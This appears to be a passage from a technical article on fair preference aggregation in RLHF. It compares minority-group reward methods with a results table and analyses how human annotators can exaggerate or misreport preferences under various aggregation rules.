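MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward function to each, and trains the policy to raise the average reward of the group where it is lowest. This gives the worst-off group priority but doesn't make its reward function more accurate.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) varied the minority's share of the data and compared separate reward functions with ones built from a shared basis learned from everyone's comparisons. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted positive, fairly short ones. In the maths task, the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score.

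| Minority's share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared basis | Maths, separate | Maths, shared basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

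The shared basis helped most when the minority was small. In the maths task, separate rewards did better once the minority reached 15%, possibly because it then had enough data of its own and the shared basis only restricted the fit. But the score for separate rewards fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority grew from 1% to 5%, so results probably vary a lot between training runs.

Mukherjee and colleagues also claim to prove a bound on every group's error that shrinks as the total amount of data grows. The bound can't hold as stated, because if the minority supplied no comparisons, nothing would determine its weights on the basis, however much data the majority provided.

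Unequal treatment can also arise later, during policy training. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) criticises the usual practice of standardising all rewards together when groups' rewards have different distributions. Zhao and colleagues describe its remedy as standardising by group. The drawback, as when a developer standardises each stakeholder's rewards, is that a nearly indifferent group gets as much influence as one with strong views.

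### The lowest estimate is usually an error

A dial set to the minimum tends to favour whoever's utility is most underestimated, even in groups much smaller than the million people in the earlier example. Suppose there are 1,000 people with equal true utilities, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 0.1. We should expect about one person's utility to be underestimated by at least 0.31. On average, the lowest estimate is 0.32 too low, compared with 0.25 in a group of 100 and 0.15 in a group of ten.

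These errors can hide a person who really is worse off. If one of the 1,000 people has a true utility of 0.3 and everyone else has 0.5, that person has the lowest estimate only about 12% of the time.

Averaging over groups reduces the problem. With 20 groups of 50 people, the error in each group's average has a standard deviation of about 0.014, and the lowest average is only about 0.026 too low. But the person with a utility of 0.3 lowers their group's average by 0.004, so the operator is unlikely to notice them.

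Another option is to average over the people with the lowest estimates. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) measures welfare among the worst-off 30% of users. In the example with equal utilities, this average is about 0.12 too low, and the error doesn't keep growing with the population. The paper's method also learns a few representative rewards instead of one per user. With two, three or five rewards, it came close to the best results in most test environments, even with noisy feedback. But so few rewards bring back the risk of dropping rare tastes.

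Developers can also move uncertain estimates towards the average. If true utilities and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best guess is halfway between a person's estimate and the population average. Someone who is truly 0.2 below the population average then appears, on average, only 0.1 below it. If all estimates are equally uncertain, the adjustment doesn't change who comes last. The adjustment helps when some people have answered far fewer questions than others, because their estimates move further.

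Lee, Kweon and colleagues point out that PRISM users average only 5.7 conversations each. They take a similar approach with basis weights, using a training loss that pulls each person's distribution towards a mixture of K shared distributions. This should help people with common tastes who have given few answers, but it could misrepresent someone whose tastes aren't close to any of the shared distributions.

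More data also helps, though the amount needed can grow quickly. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that a number of comparisons proportional to 1/Δ⁴ is enough to identify the worst-off group, where Δ is the gap between it and the next group. Halving the gap multiplies this number by 16. They measure the gap by how random each group's ideal policy is, on the grounds that the group with the most random policy is the worst off. This holds only if rewards have a fixed zero point, because adding 10 to all of one group's rewards leaves its ideal policy unchanged but could make it the best-off group.

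### Exaggeration works, especially for groups

If N people each report a number between 0 and 1 and the system takes the average, someone whose true view is 0.6 can report 1 instead. This moves the average by 0.4/N, which is 0.04 with ten people and 0.0004 with 1,000. But if an organised bloc of 10% of the population exaggerates in this way, the average moves by 0.04 whether there are 1,000 people or a million.

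Individual influence shrinks like this only if there is a limit on how strong a preference each person can report. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person can exaggerate a preference just by choosing more consistently. Picking their preferred kind of response 98% of the time instead of 73% makes the fitted reward difference about four times as large.

People can also lie about things they don't care about. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people, whose basis weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Response A has basis rewards (0.5, 0.5) and response B has (0.75, 0). If both people report honestly, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first person claims to have weights (1, −1), A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first person's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other person's falls from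 0.5 to 0. LoRe's simplex weights would block this particular lie, because they can't be negative and the first person already has the maximum weight on the first reward.

Ordinary preference training has a similar weakness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when a developer pools comparisons from people with different tastes, the result resembles a Borda count, in which each option gets a point for every option a voter ranks below it. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A beats B by 8 points to 7. If the two B supporters pretend to prefer C to A, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

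At low p, one person can still sway the result in a large population by appearing to be the worst off, as in the earlier example from Park and colleagues. So the settings that help badly-off people most also give others the strongest reason to pretend to be badly off.

### Rules that resist exaggeration

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a method that never rewards lying can guarantee k people at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare. The proof uses a classic voting result that, with three or more options, such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Either can be terrible for everyone else.

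Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie. It estimates each person's reward weights, takes the median weight on each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. A person whose weight is already above the median gains nothing by raising it further. Ignoring logarithms and how well the comparisons cover possible policies, the most anyone can gain by lying is of order √(d/n), for d features and n comparisons per person. The loss in average welfare is at most of order

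√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

If the number of people doubles, each person has to answer four times as many questions to keep the second term the same. The proof also assumes that a policy can set every feature independently, which is doubtful for text because a response can't be both very short and very detailed.

The median also serves small minorities badly. If 990 people have a weight of 0 on religious language and ten have a weight of 1, the median is 0, and it stays 0 if more people join in the same proportions. Unlike an average, the median also depends on the choice of basis. Three people with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) have a median of (0, 0). If we describe the same people by the sum and difference of their two weights, the medians are 1 and 0, which correspond to weights of (0.5, 0.5). A developer would need to fix the meaning of the basis rewards before using the median.

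*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies two rules that completely remove the incentive to exaggerate when the system repeatedly chooses between two options. One holds a separate vote on every choice and ignores how strongly people feel. The other, random dictatorship, follows the preferences of a randomly chosen person. People do best by answering honestly under either rule, because exaggerating can't add a vote or improve anyone's chance of being picked.

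If the other 990 people disagree, the ten would never get their way under majority voting, but would get it 1% of the time under random dictatorship. Random dictatorship also spread welfare most evenly on Community Alignment, though it reduced average welfare by 26%, a substantial loss but far smaller than the worst case. It would also sometimes let a single person with dangerous preferences decide, so a public assistant would still need limits on what anyone can choose.

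Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues also show how to maximise average welfare while capping the harm to any person or group. But if the system relies on people to report their own harm, a cap gives them a reason to exaggerate. Neither Wojtowicz and colleagues nor Kleine Buening and colleagues measure how often real annotators lie, so it's hard to say how much welfare is worth giving up to prevent lying.
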